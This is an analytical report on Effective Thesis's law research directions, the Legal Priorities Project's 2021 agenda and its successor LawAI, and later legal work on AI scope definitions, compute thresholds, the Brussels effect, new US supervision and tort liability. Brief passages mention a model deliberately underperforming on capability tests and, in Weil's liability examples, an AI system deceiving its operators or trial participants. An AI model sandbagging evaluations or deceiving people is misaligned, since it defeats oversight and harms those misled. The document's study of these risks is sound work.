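# Effective Thesis's research directions for law students: AI regulation and longtermist law

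## What is Effective Thesis's law page, and how are law students meant to use it?

Effective Thesis is a charity registered in Czechia that helps university students choose thesis topics where research might do an unusual amount of good. David Janku founded it in July 2017 with help from other members of the Czech Effective Altruism Association. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. *Effective Thesis project review* (Janku and Kulveit, 2018) says that in its first year the project offered students topics tied to the movement's causes.

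Effective Thesis starts with theses because they take so much time. Its *Our Mission* estimates that an undergraduate or master's thesis takes 300 to 600 hours and a PhD thesis more than 6,000. Students will spend those hours anyway, so choosing a better topic may take little extra effort. The charity says it has supported over 2,000 students and coached more than 500 of them one-on-one.

Effective Thesis calls the problem areas it recommends "research directions", and its *Finding an impactful research direction* sets out three tests for them. Importance is the total gain in welfare from solving the problem, neglectedness is how little money and effort already goes into it, and tractability is whether more research could make progress. The staff estimate that picking the best area might multiply the good a student does by ten to a hundred.

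Much of the legal material also depends on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Effective Thesis argues for this view on the grounds that a vast number of sentient beings could yet exist and that policymakers and researchers seldom consider the future. Longtermists worry especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

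### The argument for legal research

Julian Guidote wrote the introduction to Effective Thesis' *Law*, a short page for law students who wonder whether their subject can help with the issues this report covers. Guidote begins by explaining that legal researchers compare old, current, foreign and even not-yet-existing laws, along with their contexts, to draw conclusions about what the law is, how it came to be, or what it should be.

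Guidote argues that because laws dictate when a state and its citizens may use violence, good legal analysis can help people recognise and stop extreme violence by states. Guidote's example is Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944 after studying patterns of state persecution. Once the word existed, intergovernmental bodies could prohibit genocide, researchers could study its causes, and advocates could campaign against it. Guidote thinks similar work could help with present suffering, with conflicts between great powers, and with preventing mass suffering, for instance through sanctions on states that show warning signs.

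Laws also shape daily conditions and expectations. Guidote's example is Derrick Bell, the first Black tenured law professor at Harvard and an intellectual forefather of critical race theory. Guidote describes the theory as a framework for tracking how well measures against institutional racism work, and says it provided the methodological basis for affirmative action and efforts to reduce hate speech. Guidote suggests that similar research could reduce discrimination against non-human animals or improve how institutions make decisions.

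Guidote concludes only that legal theses *can* be highly effective, and two examples are enough to support a claim that weak. They are not enough to predict what a student should expect. Lemkin and Bell are famous because they succeeded, and a student would also need to know how many legal scholars tried something similar and changed nothing. Guidote also describes both men as professors and credits neither achievement to a thesis.

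The causal claims are also a little imprecise. Lemkin campaigned for years before the United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948, so the word alone did not get it outlawed. Affirmative action in the United States began in the 1960s, before critical race theory existed, so the theory cannot have led to the policy, though it may have supplied later arguments for it.

Despite the complaint about famous cases, students should look at rare successes if, as Effective Thesis's staff believe, a few pieces of research account for most of the good that research does. But the chance of an exceptional result then matters most, and Guidote doesn't estimate it.

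Elsewhere, Effective Thesis tells undergraduates and master's students who might go into research that a thesis is mainly for building skills and finding out whether research suits them, and that new findings are secondary. Students planning other careers can use the thesis to learn about a problem they mean to work on later. For a typical law student, this case is more believable than the one based on Lemkin, because it does not require the thesis to change anything.

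### Where the AI questions are

Guidote's text does not mention AI, longtermism or existential risk. Two headings follow it, one for further examples of work on the recommended directions and one for research agendas. The legal questions about AI are in a separate profile, *Governance of artificial intelligence*, which Effective Thesis staff wrote for students of about ten subjects, including law.

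The profile opens by arguing that AI governance research is urgent because AI could bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, perhaps within a few decades. Most experts in a 2022 survey put the chance of AI leading to extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more, and 48% put it at 10% or more. The profile defines AI governance research as the study of the norms, laws, politics and institutions that will affect how AI's development and use turn out for society.

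Effective Thesis then gives law students three groups of questions quoted from *Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda*, which the Legal Priorities Project (now the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI) published in January 2021.

- **Spread of EU rules.** Rules made in the EU often travel beyond it, because firms find it easier to apply them everywhere or because other states copy them. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Will it happen with AI, or will there be a race to the bottom in which countries undercut one another's minimum safety standards?
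- **Design of safety regulation.** Which systems, uses or developers should an AI safety law cover? Do regulators need new instruments? How can they monitor and enforce compliance? Do they need stronger forms of supervision, and if they do, would those violate civil rights and liberties?
- **Dangerous knowledge.** Should the law restrict certain kinds of scientific knowledge, so that malevolent actors cannot gain control of dangerous AI? If so, how, and how far would constitutional law allow it?

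Any one of these would be too big for a master's thesis, and the middle group alone would keep a research institute busy.

Effective Thesis gives the date of the last update as 8/11/2023. This must be 8 November rather than 11 August, because the staff refer to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the start of that November. The legal questions are older. The staff copied them from the agenda along with its citations, which give students a useful first reading list, but none of the works cited for these questions is later than 2020.

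The 2021 agenda also has a question on liability, or who should pay when AI causes harm, but Effective Thesis does not quote it in the profile. This omission matters for law students in particular, because liability is the part of the subject most like what they already learn in a torts course. A student who starts with the profile will find the question only by opening the agenda.

The same selection appears in a list of questions that a member of the effective altruism movement compiled in January 2022 for a university group on effective altruism and law. Every student at that university had to write a term paper to graduate, and the compiler wanted them to have useful topics to choose from. The compiler took most of the questions from Effective Thesis and the 2021 agenda, copying or lightly rewording them and leaving out their citations. The AI part breaks the three groups into nine questions.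 Liability appears in the list only under dangerous pathogens, as a possible way to deter laboratory accidents. Since the list is almost two years older than the profile's last update, the selection probably dates from an earlier version of the profile and the staff probably didn't change it in 2023.

### From a question to a thesis

Law students go through several steps to get from these pages to a finished thesis, and have to do most of the work themselves. Effective Thesis's older hub, *Discipline introductions*, covered six subjects but not law, and sent students of other subjects straight to the profiles of research directions. A law student can now start with Guidote's introduction, go on to the AI governance profile, and open the agenda from there. Winter, Schuett, Martínez and seven co-authors argue in the agenda for choosing legal research topics by their importance. They also describe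 promising projects and the existing literature in four main areas: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design, and research on how to do this kind of research.

The next step is to narrow the question. Suppose a master's student likes the question of what an AI safety law should cover, which has no jurisdiction, statute or method. The student might instead compare how two particular statutes decide which developers they apply to, and whether a developer could easily avoid being covered by either. A law faculty would recognise that question, and one person could answer it in a few hundred hours. Effective Thesis' *Our advice for an impactful research career* includes a guide to writing a "theory of change", a step-by-step plan of how the research would lead to some effect in the world. In this plan, the student would have to name somebody who drafts or amends such statutes and might read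 the result.

The student then needs a supervisor. Effective Thesis advises undergraduates and master's students to put a skilled supervisor ahead of a pressing problem, which can mean passing over the topics on its own list. If no good supervisor is available for the AI topic, it suggests they take a topic that teaches them more and return to AI later, perhaps for a PhD. Where the university allows it, a second supervisor from outside academia, such as someone at a think tank, can make the thesis more useful and help the student find a job. Effective Thesis warns PhD students that they may get stuck in their field. It has found this effect stronger in economics, psychology and engineering than in philosophy or the life sciences, and gives no view on law.

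In the profile, the staff also offer coaching, introductions to researchers in the field, and databases of possible supervisors and of funding for PhD students. For years, Effective Thesis called coaching its core service.

Effective Thesis' *AI Safety research questions database*, a prototype that staff put together in August 2024, partly fills the gap on liability. In one entry, the researcher Lewis Hammond asks which developers should be liable when several AI systems acting together cause harm and no single system is to blame. Another entry points to LawAI's work on liability and insurance. Markus Anderljung asks how to define "frontier AI" for regulation, and a set of questions covers whether Californian AI laws spread to other states and countries in the way that EU rules might. Hammond's entry explains its problem at some length, while the LawAI entries all carry the same generic description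 and a link. The staff mark nearly all the entries as suitable for everyone from undergraduates to PhD students, which doesn't help much in judging how large each question is.

By 2026, Effective Thesis's main offer for students still choosing a topic was the Accelerator, a free eight-week course open to students of any subject and level. The autumn cohort was due to finish in early December. Participants spend three to eight hours a week on worksheets and a weekly discussion, either online with the staff or in a small group led by a trained student or graduate at their own university. They are expected to start with an area of interest and finish with a thesis proposal and a theory of change. Students who already know what they want can apply for a three-month fellowship, in which the staff match them with a mentor or an organisation, according to Effective Thesis's *Make your thesis matter*.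 Neither programme is specific to law, so a law student would still need someone in the faculty to judge whether the proposal is sound as legal research.

### Does it work?

The most detailed evidence comes from an evaluation of the year from June 2021 to June 2022. Effective Thesis surveyed 549 people who had used its services, and 97 replied, about 18%. Staff also conducted interviews and searched lists of prize-winners and fellows for names they knew. They were looking for "high-impact cases", meaning students Effective Thesis had greatly influenced and whose careers looked promising. As in the previous year's evaluation, Effective Thesis assumed that a small number of people account for most of its effect.

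They found 15 new cases. Nine of the short-term ones were people who had applied during that year, and the headline estimate rests on those nine. The staff multiplied by five, because only about a fifth of the students had answered, and by three, because only a third had yet reached their thesis deadline:

9 × 5 × 3 = 135

About 53% of earlier cases had lasted, so they expected 71 of the 135 to last. They spent about $160,000, or roughly $1,200 for each short-term case and $2,250 for each lasting one.

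The multiplication by five is questionable because it assumes that students who ignored the survey had benefited as often as those who answered it. People are surely more likely to reply to a charity that has helped them. The staff concede this and call the estimate "perhaps still a bit inflated", but it could be inflated by more than that. If the students who did not reply included no high-impact cases, the total would be 27 and each would have cost about $5,900. The staff also chose the cases themselves and had no comparison group, only the students' own guesses about what would have happened without the charity.

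Students who had coaching valued the contacts and career advice more than the help with choosing or refining a topic, which surprised the staff. Of 25 respondents who had used the supervisor database, two had found someone through it, and only one of those was a PhD supervisor. Around 60% of users were considerably engaged with effective altruism when they applied, so the results may not apply to a law student who has never heard of it. The staff broke the results down by service, not by subject.

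Effective Thesis planned to repeat the evaluation every 12 months, but the 2021–22 one seems to be the latest it has published. The newer figures are student counts and a score. Effective Thesis reports that the Accelerator cohort before the autumn 2026 one gave the course 9.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. The score shows that participants liked the course but doesn't measure what became of their theses. The charity estimates that effects on careers take two or three years to show, so its staff could now go back to the 2021–22 students and check how many of the 71 lasting cases exist.

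None of the 29 entries in Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses*, which lists work by students the charity coached, has the label "law". The closest are two in political science: Jia Yuan's on governing autonomous weapons, which is also labelled sociology, and Brandon Perry's on the international governance of AI. Five entries have no subject label. One of these is about label smoothing in image segmentation, but a law thesis could be among the other four. The charity has coached more than 500 students, and some of those not listed may well have written on law.

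## Why does the Legal Priorities Project want lawyers to work on the long-term future?

The AI questions that Effective Thesis passes on to law students trace back to the Legal Priorities Project, which members of Harvard Law School's effective altruism group came up with in autumn 2018. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez started the project in late 2019 with help from Cullen O'Keefe and others, and it launched publicly in August 2020 with funding from the philanthropist Ben Delo. The founders hoped to create a new field, legal priorities research, in which scholars choose questions by how much the answers would help with the world's most pressing problems. The project's research agenda followed in January 2021, and three years later the project had become LawAI and worked only on AI.

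### The argument

Winter and colleagues begin by arguing that people today are better off because earlier generations left them knowledge, wealth and institutions, and that later generations could gain in the same way. But growing knowledge has also brought nuclear weapons, climate change and the prospect of engineered pandemics and dangerous AI, which at worst could cause human extinction. Winter and colleagues wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists quickly developed a vaccine but most institutions still failed to contain the virus.

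From there the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people do now may decide whether future people exist and how well they live (an empirical claim).
2. The interests of those future people matter (a moral claim).
3. Politics and markets do not represent them (empirical).
4. Some risks and opportunities are far greater than others (empirical).
5. The law can do something about the greatest ones, and few legal scholars study them (empirical).
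6. Legal scholars should therefore choose questions by how important and neglected they are (the conclusion, which is moral).

The conclusion depends on another moral assumption, that scholars ought to choose topics by how much good the work would do. Many choose out of curiosity, or think their job is to explain the law accurately, and no fact about risk shows they are wrong.

People who agree that future people matter can also mean very different things by it. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to leave the people of 2150 a ruined planet. It is much more contentious to say that if nobody is alive in 2150, the lives that never began are themselves a loss. Yet this view is what makes extinction so much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Winter and colleagues say that they are very uncertain about both the moral and the factual claims, and that they set out their assumptions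 partly so that others can object.

### What the agenda covers

The first of the agenda's three parts gives the philosophical foundations and a method for choosing problems. The second covers AI and the other three main areas, including "meta-research" on how to choose legal topics, such as whether to focus on national, comparative or international law. The third covers space governance and animal law, which the authors thought promising but had not yet compared properly with the other areas. The project had extreme climate change as a focus area in 2020, dropped it from the main list in 2021, and brought it back as an extra chapter in 2022.

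The AI chapter has four branches, and everything Effective Thesis quotes comes from the one on existential risk. Winter and colleagues divide that branch into accident, misuse and structural risks, a scheme they take from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system. One legal question is whether criminal law already punishes people who raise the risk of an existential accident. The example given is section 221 of the German Criminal Code, which makes it a crime to endanger someone by leaving them in a helpless situation. Training a dangerous model is very different from that, but a German criminal lawyer could work out what the provision covers.

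Misuse means using AI to do harm. A terrorist group could use AI-based weapons, or a government could use AI surveillance to suppress its opponents permanently. On surveillance, Winter and colleagues ask what limits constitutional law places on a state's use of facial recognition.

Structural risks come from AI's effects on its surroundings. For instance, if AI could find the weapons that a country keeps for retaliation, the threat of mutual destruction would no longer deter a first strike. This could happen even if nobody misused the system and it worked perfectly. For these risks, the Legal Priorities Project asks how effective treaties are at banning particular uses of AI. It also worries about races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of one another.

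This division is useful to lawyers because it follows intent, which they already care about. Accidents suggest negligence claims and safety rules, misuse suggests criminal law, and structural risks suggest treaties or competition law, since there may be no wrongdoer to sue. But the boundaries are loose. A race between developers makes accidents more likely, and the authors note that structural risks can overlap with both other kinds.

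The branch on suffering risks deals with suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. An AI system with almost the right values might fill the world with miserable minds instead of happy ones. People might run simulations in which artificial minds suffer, or an AI system might cause suffering to carry out a threat. Winter and colleagues ask at what point the law should protect artificial minds, and suggest widening extortion laws to cover such threats. They say it is unclear what the law could do about malicious AI systems beyond extortion law and treaties.

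The remaining branches are closer to ordinary policy. One question is who should get the money if AI makes a few companies enormously rich. Under one proposal, the "Windfall Clause", a company commits in advance to give away a meaningful share of any profits that are large relative to the world economy. Other topics include antitrust law, corporate governance and intellectual property. The meta-research questions are whether to hold off on regulating AI for fear of a backlash, how to keep the law adaptable, and what legal scholars think about AI's long-term effects.

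### Objections

Winter and colleagues admit that many of the projects are too broad for a single paper. One paragraph on accidents contains 13 questions. They leave the narrowing to whoever takes up a project. Jonas Schuett, one of the ten authors, managed it with the question of what AI regulation should cover. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, he advises legislators to avoid the term "AI" and define the risks they want to reduce. But Schuett had already written about legal definitions of AI in 2019, so his paper is weak evidence that a newcomer could do the same with only the agenda as a guide.

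The risk estimates are subjective as well. Winter and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 10%, and Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who puts the chance of a serious catastrophe at 1% to 10%. They also cite a survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance that had similar results. In a footnote they tell readers to treat such numbers cautiously, and they conclude only that leading experts think the risk is high enough to take seriously.

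Even this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who think AI is safe seldom go into AI safety. The 2022 survey that Effective Thesis cites is better evidence, since it covered AI researchers more generally, and concern was still widespread. The argument would work about as well if Ord's estimate were 1% instead of 10%, though not if it were one in a billion.

Many people reject longtermism. Some doubt that anyone can predict what a law will do in 500 years, and others think that people alive now have a stronger claim to help. These objections matter less for most of the AI chapter, because a catastrophe within 100 years would hit people who are already alive, along with their children and grandchildren. A lawyer who cares only about them still has a good reason to work on accidents and misuse, provided the probabilities are anywhere near right. The arguments depend more on longtermism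 in the parts about vast numbers of artificial minds, or about using foundation and tax law to build up resources for later generations.

In *Legal scholarship*, david_reinstein and Dylan R. (2024) argue that scholarship can change the law because judges cite it, legislators draw on it, and students who read it may later argue it in court. They were making the case for adding law to the subjects covered by The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public and was considering the addition. Their main example is an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis set out a right to privacy. Seventy-five years later, in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the US Supreme Court relied on a right to marital privacy when it struck down a ban on contraception.

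The example is a bit awkward because seventy-five years is a long time to wait if advanced AI is close, and the influence was indirect. The discussion of the article in *Griswold* came from a dissenting judge, Hugo Black, who pointed out that Warren and Brandeis had wanted people to be able to sue over invasions of their private affairs, which is quite different from a constitutional limit on what states may ban.

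david_reinstein and Dylan R. have doubts of their own. Students run the top American law journals, usually with about two years of legal study behind them. According to a law professor they consulted, an author can submit to 50 or 100 journals at once, and the editors may read only the abstract and perhaps the introduction. Publication in a famous journal therefore says little about whether the argument is right. It is also hard to predict what a judge or legislator will do with an article even if they read it. The Unjournal has not settled the matter by trying. In The Unjournal's *Curating and evaluating high-impact legal research*, an update from June 2026, david_reinstein explains that the pilot is still waiting for an established legal scholar to help lead it.

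Legal researchers can also try to influence policy without publishing in journals. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said it planned to write more reports and primers, because it could tailor them to decision-makers and deliver them faster. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes even more direct work. Winter advised the European AI Office while it drafted a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and colleagues briefed congressional staff on a proposal to suspend state AI laws. But LawAI mostly reports what its staff did, which doesn't show how different the code would have been without Winter.

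### From the long-term future to AI

The Legal Priorities Project explained why it was concentrating on AI in the same annual report, posted in May 2023. Forecasters expected transformative AI sooner than before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take AI seriously, and researchers were starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations. Meanwhile, academics and policymakers had become less open to longtermism since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading funder of longtermist causes. The project also thought it had done well in arguing for the legal protection of future generations, and expected further work on this to achieve less.

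The reason about FTX concerns what an audience will listen to, and most of the others concern where the next year of work would do the most good. None of them is that longtermism is false. The organisation changed its name in the winter of 2023–24, and by February 2024 it was recruiting summer fellows as LawAI. LawAI now says it made the change because AI came to look like the highest-priority legal challenge and rigorous legal research on it was lacking. These are the agenda's own tests of importance and neglect, but this time only AI passed them.

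The organisation has grown since the move. It spent about $1.1 million in 2022 and had roughly six full-time staff. In 2025 LawAI spent $5.1 million, grew to 28 staff and received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships, up from 638 the year before. Its stated aim is to promote security, welfare and the rule of law. Winter still writes about humanity's trajectory, but over "decades to come", a shorter horizon than the agenda's.

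### The later agendas

Other legal scholars reached similar questions without starting from future generations. In August 2023, more than 20 lawyers, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco as the Legal AI Safety Initiative. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions that resulted. It bases its case on the danger of large-scale harm to human life, limb and freedom, and on what lawyers are good at. Lawyers have long dealt with agents who are supposed to serve somebody else's interests but may not, and the paper treats aligning AI with human goals as another instance of this problem.

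Their list has 10 background entries and 54 more under 11 headings, most of which are fields of law. It is easier for students to use than the 2021 agenda because a student of tax or antitrust law can go straight to the right heading and probably knows who could supervise the topic. Some of the questions are also much narrower, such as whether the US government would owe compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, or whether companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development. The list leans heavily towards American law, so students elsewhere would have to adapt many of the questions to their own legal systems.

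LawAI's *Research* lists the workstreams of its three teams, which include regulatory institutions, computing power, liability and insurance, the EU's AI Act, AI agents, and international bodies. In *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) add topics that LawAI may take up later and that they would like others to start on now. They want proposals that respond to a reasonable forecast, allow progress despite uncertainty, suit many worldviews, and reduce some of the largest risks while letting society enjoy AI's benefits.

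LawAI has continued and expanded work on several of the questions from 2021. The passage on accidents included only one short question about liability, but LawAI published at least four research articles on liability or insurance between February and April 2026. It also has workstreams on the questions about regulators, enforcement and a new global organisation. The worry about regulating too early or too late has become its theme for 2026, "radical optionality", which means research and policies that keep options open while nobody knows how AI will develop.

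LawAI has dropped biology, space and animals, along with new research on general legal protection for future generations. Within AI, it has no workstream on suffering risks or on sharing windfall profits, though Arbel and colleagues ask how tax law could spread the gains fairly. Winter and colleagues had called suffering risks highly neglected, especially in legal research. The later requirement that a topic suit many worldviews works against subjects like this one, which are likely to be neglected because most people find them bizarre.

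The biggest new subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. LawAI's main proposal is "law-following AI", which Salib, Sargeant and colleagues define in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* as agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The first behavior would address misuse and the second would address accidents. A forerunner of the idea appears in the 2021 agenda, which O'Keefe also co-wrote, as the question of how far the law could stand in for the values an AI system should have.

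The 2021 chapter also covered a related question, when governments should control advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what should happen if a government builds it, because most proposals for regulation assume that private companies will. They suggest studying how officials handled safety in projects like the Manhattan Project, and which checks and balances would apply to a new one. They also want rules for AI that a company uses internally before releasing it, which the 2021 chapter doesn't cover.

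In 2021, Winter and colleagues discussed AI-enabled repression mainly as something an authoritarian state might do. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an agenda from May 2026, extends the concern to the United States. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or tell journalists about them, but its authors expect AI systems to do neither unless the law requires it. They ask whether engineers could design government AI to obey court orders automatically, and whether it could report abuses to Congress.

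## What do the questions on AI regulation and liability ask, and how far have they been answered?

The 2021 agenda gives only a sentence or two each to the scope of AI safety laws, the spread of EU rules, the need for new regulators or stronger supervision, and liability. Legal scholars have since written long papers on some of these questions, and governments have started to answer others before such papers were written.

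### What should an AI law cover?

Every statute needs a scope definition, which sets out whom the law applies to. It is hard to say in the abstract what a good one for AI would look like. Schuett made the question answerable by first working out the requirements any legal definition must meet.

Some requirements for a definition come from higher-ranking law. EU legislation may not go further than its aims require, so a definition should not cover harmless systems. The EU principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine against vague statutes both protect people's ability to know their duties, so the wording has to be precise and understandable. A definition should also cover the dangerous systems, still work as technology changes, and rely on information officials can get.

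Schuett then tests existing definitions of "AI" against this list and finds that the term clearly meets only one requirement, flexibility. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers game-playing programs that don't need regulation. It could also miss a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. Definitions that refer to human intelligence are vague because people disagree about what intelligence is.

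Schuett suggests that legislators define risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead. Examples are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards (a technique), facial recognition (a use), and making decisions without a human (a capability). He expects uses to matter most, but recommends combining the categories. His example is a law on facial recognition for law enforcement that applies only to systems based on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

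Each extra condition narrows the law, which helps to exclude harmless systems but makes it easier to miss dangerous ones. A police force could avoid Schuett's imaginary law by buying a system that does the same job but learned it another way.

Rules based on use are also not much help with general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses. For these models, legislators have mostly turned to compute thresholds, which apply duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, or only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked the order in January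 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ and adds further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The fullest legal defence of these thresholds is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a LawAI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025). More compute generally makes a model more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. Developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, and regulators can check the amount afterwards. Training at this scale also costs so much that the thresholds don't affect universities and small companies. Tests of a model's capabilities can only be run once the model exists, there is no standard method for them, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, although such tests seem more direct than measuring compute.

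The article describes several weaknesses of compute thresholds. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. When researchers set a drug-discovery system called MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Better algorithms also have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, developers could match today's 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half years, so a threshold will soon cover the wrong models unless it is updated.

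For these reasons, Pistillo and colleagues treat a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same approach, in which models above a compute threshold are evaluated and what happens to them next depends on the results. This is reasonable for large general-purpose models, but it doesn't address small, specialized models like MegaSyn.

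There are still plenty of questions for a thesis to answer. Pistillo and colleagues ask how an authority could verify that a model's training data is mainly biological, and whether the law should also count compute used after training or while the model is running. The European Commission may change the 10²⁵ threshold and may also designate models that fall below it, so a student of EU law could ask a narrower question about how far it can use these powers before a developer could successfully challenge a decision in court.

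### Will EU rules spread?

Lawyers call the Brussels effect de facto when companies apply EU rules everywhere and de jure when other governments copy them. The EU's data protection regulation had both effects. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that companies would follow parts of the AI Act, then only a proposal, outside the EU (a de facto effect) and that other governments would copy parts of it (a de jure effect). The de facto effect requires a large market, strict rules, competent regulators, customers who will stay even if compliance makes the product worse or more expensive, and a high cost of making two versions. These conditions vary between products. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably sell EU-compliant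 medical devices and some worker-management systems abroad, but that credit scoring was too regional for this. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the law.

Others doubt that the spread would do much good. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) agree that the AI Act will probably influence the world, but point out that it is modelled on product safety law. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity, which does not suit fundamental rights that are eroded by many small intrusions. Countries that copy the Act would also copy this gap.

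By 2025 the prediction looked less likely to hold. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) expects regulators to learn from one another, with the EU as one participant among several. AI's risks are less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, and much of the Act only sets out procedures. The Trump administration was also pushing back against EU digital rules. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many governments now want their own AI models, and that subsidies and export controls matter more in this market than they did for social media.

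None of this is evidence about what companies have done. Crum says it was too early for an empirical verdict. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Siegmann and Anderljung expected these duties to have the strongest de facto effect, so nobody can fully test their main prediction until the duties apply, although some companies may comply early.

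The delay looks a little like the race to the bottom in another of the agenda's questions, but the EU has postponed these duties rather than repealed them, and the same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps.

A student who wants to study the de facto effect now would do better with general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The student could compare what one developer does for European users with what it does elsewhere. It is hard to show that the EU caused the company's behaviour, because the company might have done the same anyway or might be complying with California law. The de jure effect is easier to study within a law faculty, since a student can compare a foreign AI bill with the AI Act clause by clause and then check whether legislators mentioned the EU in their debates.

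### New regulators and stronger supervision

The United States has introduced substantial supervision of AI developers without passing a law on it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

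Members of Congress have proposed something more formal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

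Their sponsors clearly think the country needs a new regulator, but one may not work better than an existing agency with more staff. The informal system raises good questions for a student of administrative law: did Congress give the Commerce Department the power to use export controls in this way, and how could a company challenge such an order? Whether stronger supervision would violate civil liberties is a constitutional question.

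### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

Liability should make people careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Under current American law, someone injured by an AI system would usually have to prove negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is hard because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and "not building the system" doesn't count. Weil therefore favours strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to the rule for people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for injuries however careful they were.

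Strict liability still fails for the largest harms. A large enough award would bankrupt the developer, and after a bad enough catastrophe there may be no working court to make one. A developer that considers only its own liability has no reason to care about losses beyond what it could be made to pay.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, for the catastrophe the developer risked.

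Take an invented case. Releasing a certain model creates a one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in harm that no court could collect. The expected harm is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million

Suppose that the same conduct causes a smaller, compensable accident once in 100 times. For the developer to pay $10 million on average, each such accident has to carry an extra

$10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion

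on top of ordinary compensation. The developer would then find it worth spending up to $10 million to remove the risk.

The full formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also divides the money among the victims:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected uncollectable harm, which is $10 million in the invented case. CP is that plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. So a developer would pay more for an accident in which a model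 deceived its operators than for one that had little to do with any catastrophe.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a different example. An AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim gets an extra $20 million. But the example doesn't divide the expected harm by the chance that an accident of this kind would happen. The $2 billion total is right only if the accident was certain. If it had a one-in-ten chance, the total should have been $20 billion.

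The most obvious difficulty is estimating the probability of catastrophe. In the invented case, the extra award rises to $10 billion if the jury thinks the chance was one in 100,000, and falls to $100 million if it thinks the chance was one in ten million. Nobody can currently tell these probabilities apart with much confidence. Weil suggests that experts test, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model could take it and whether it would. Weil also argues that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed to make it because it has seen how the system failed.

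The point about regulators is fair, but the one about juries is weaker than it looks. The formula requires the jury to use the risk a reasonable developer would have seen before the accident. Weil says the accident can suggest which routes to examine but should not change how likely they seem, so the jury loses much of its advantage.

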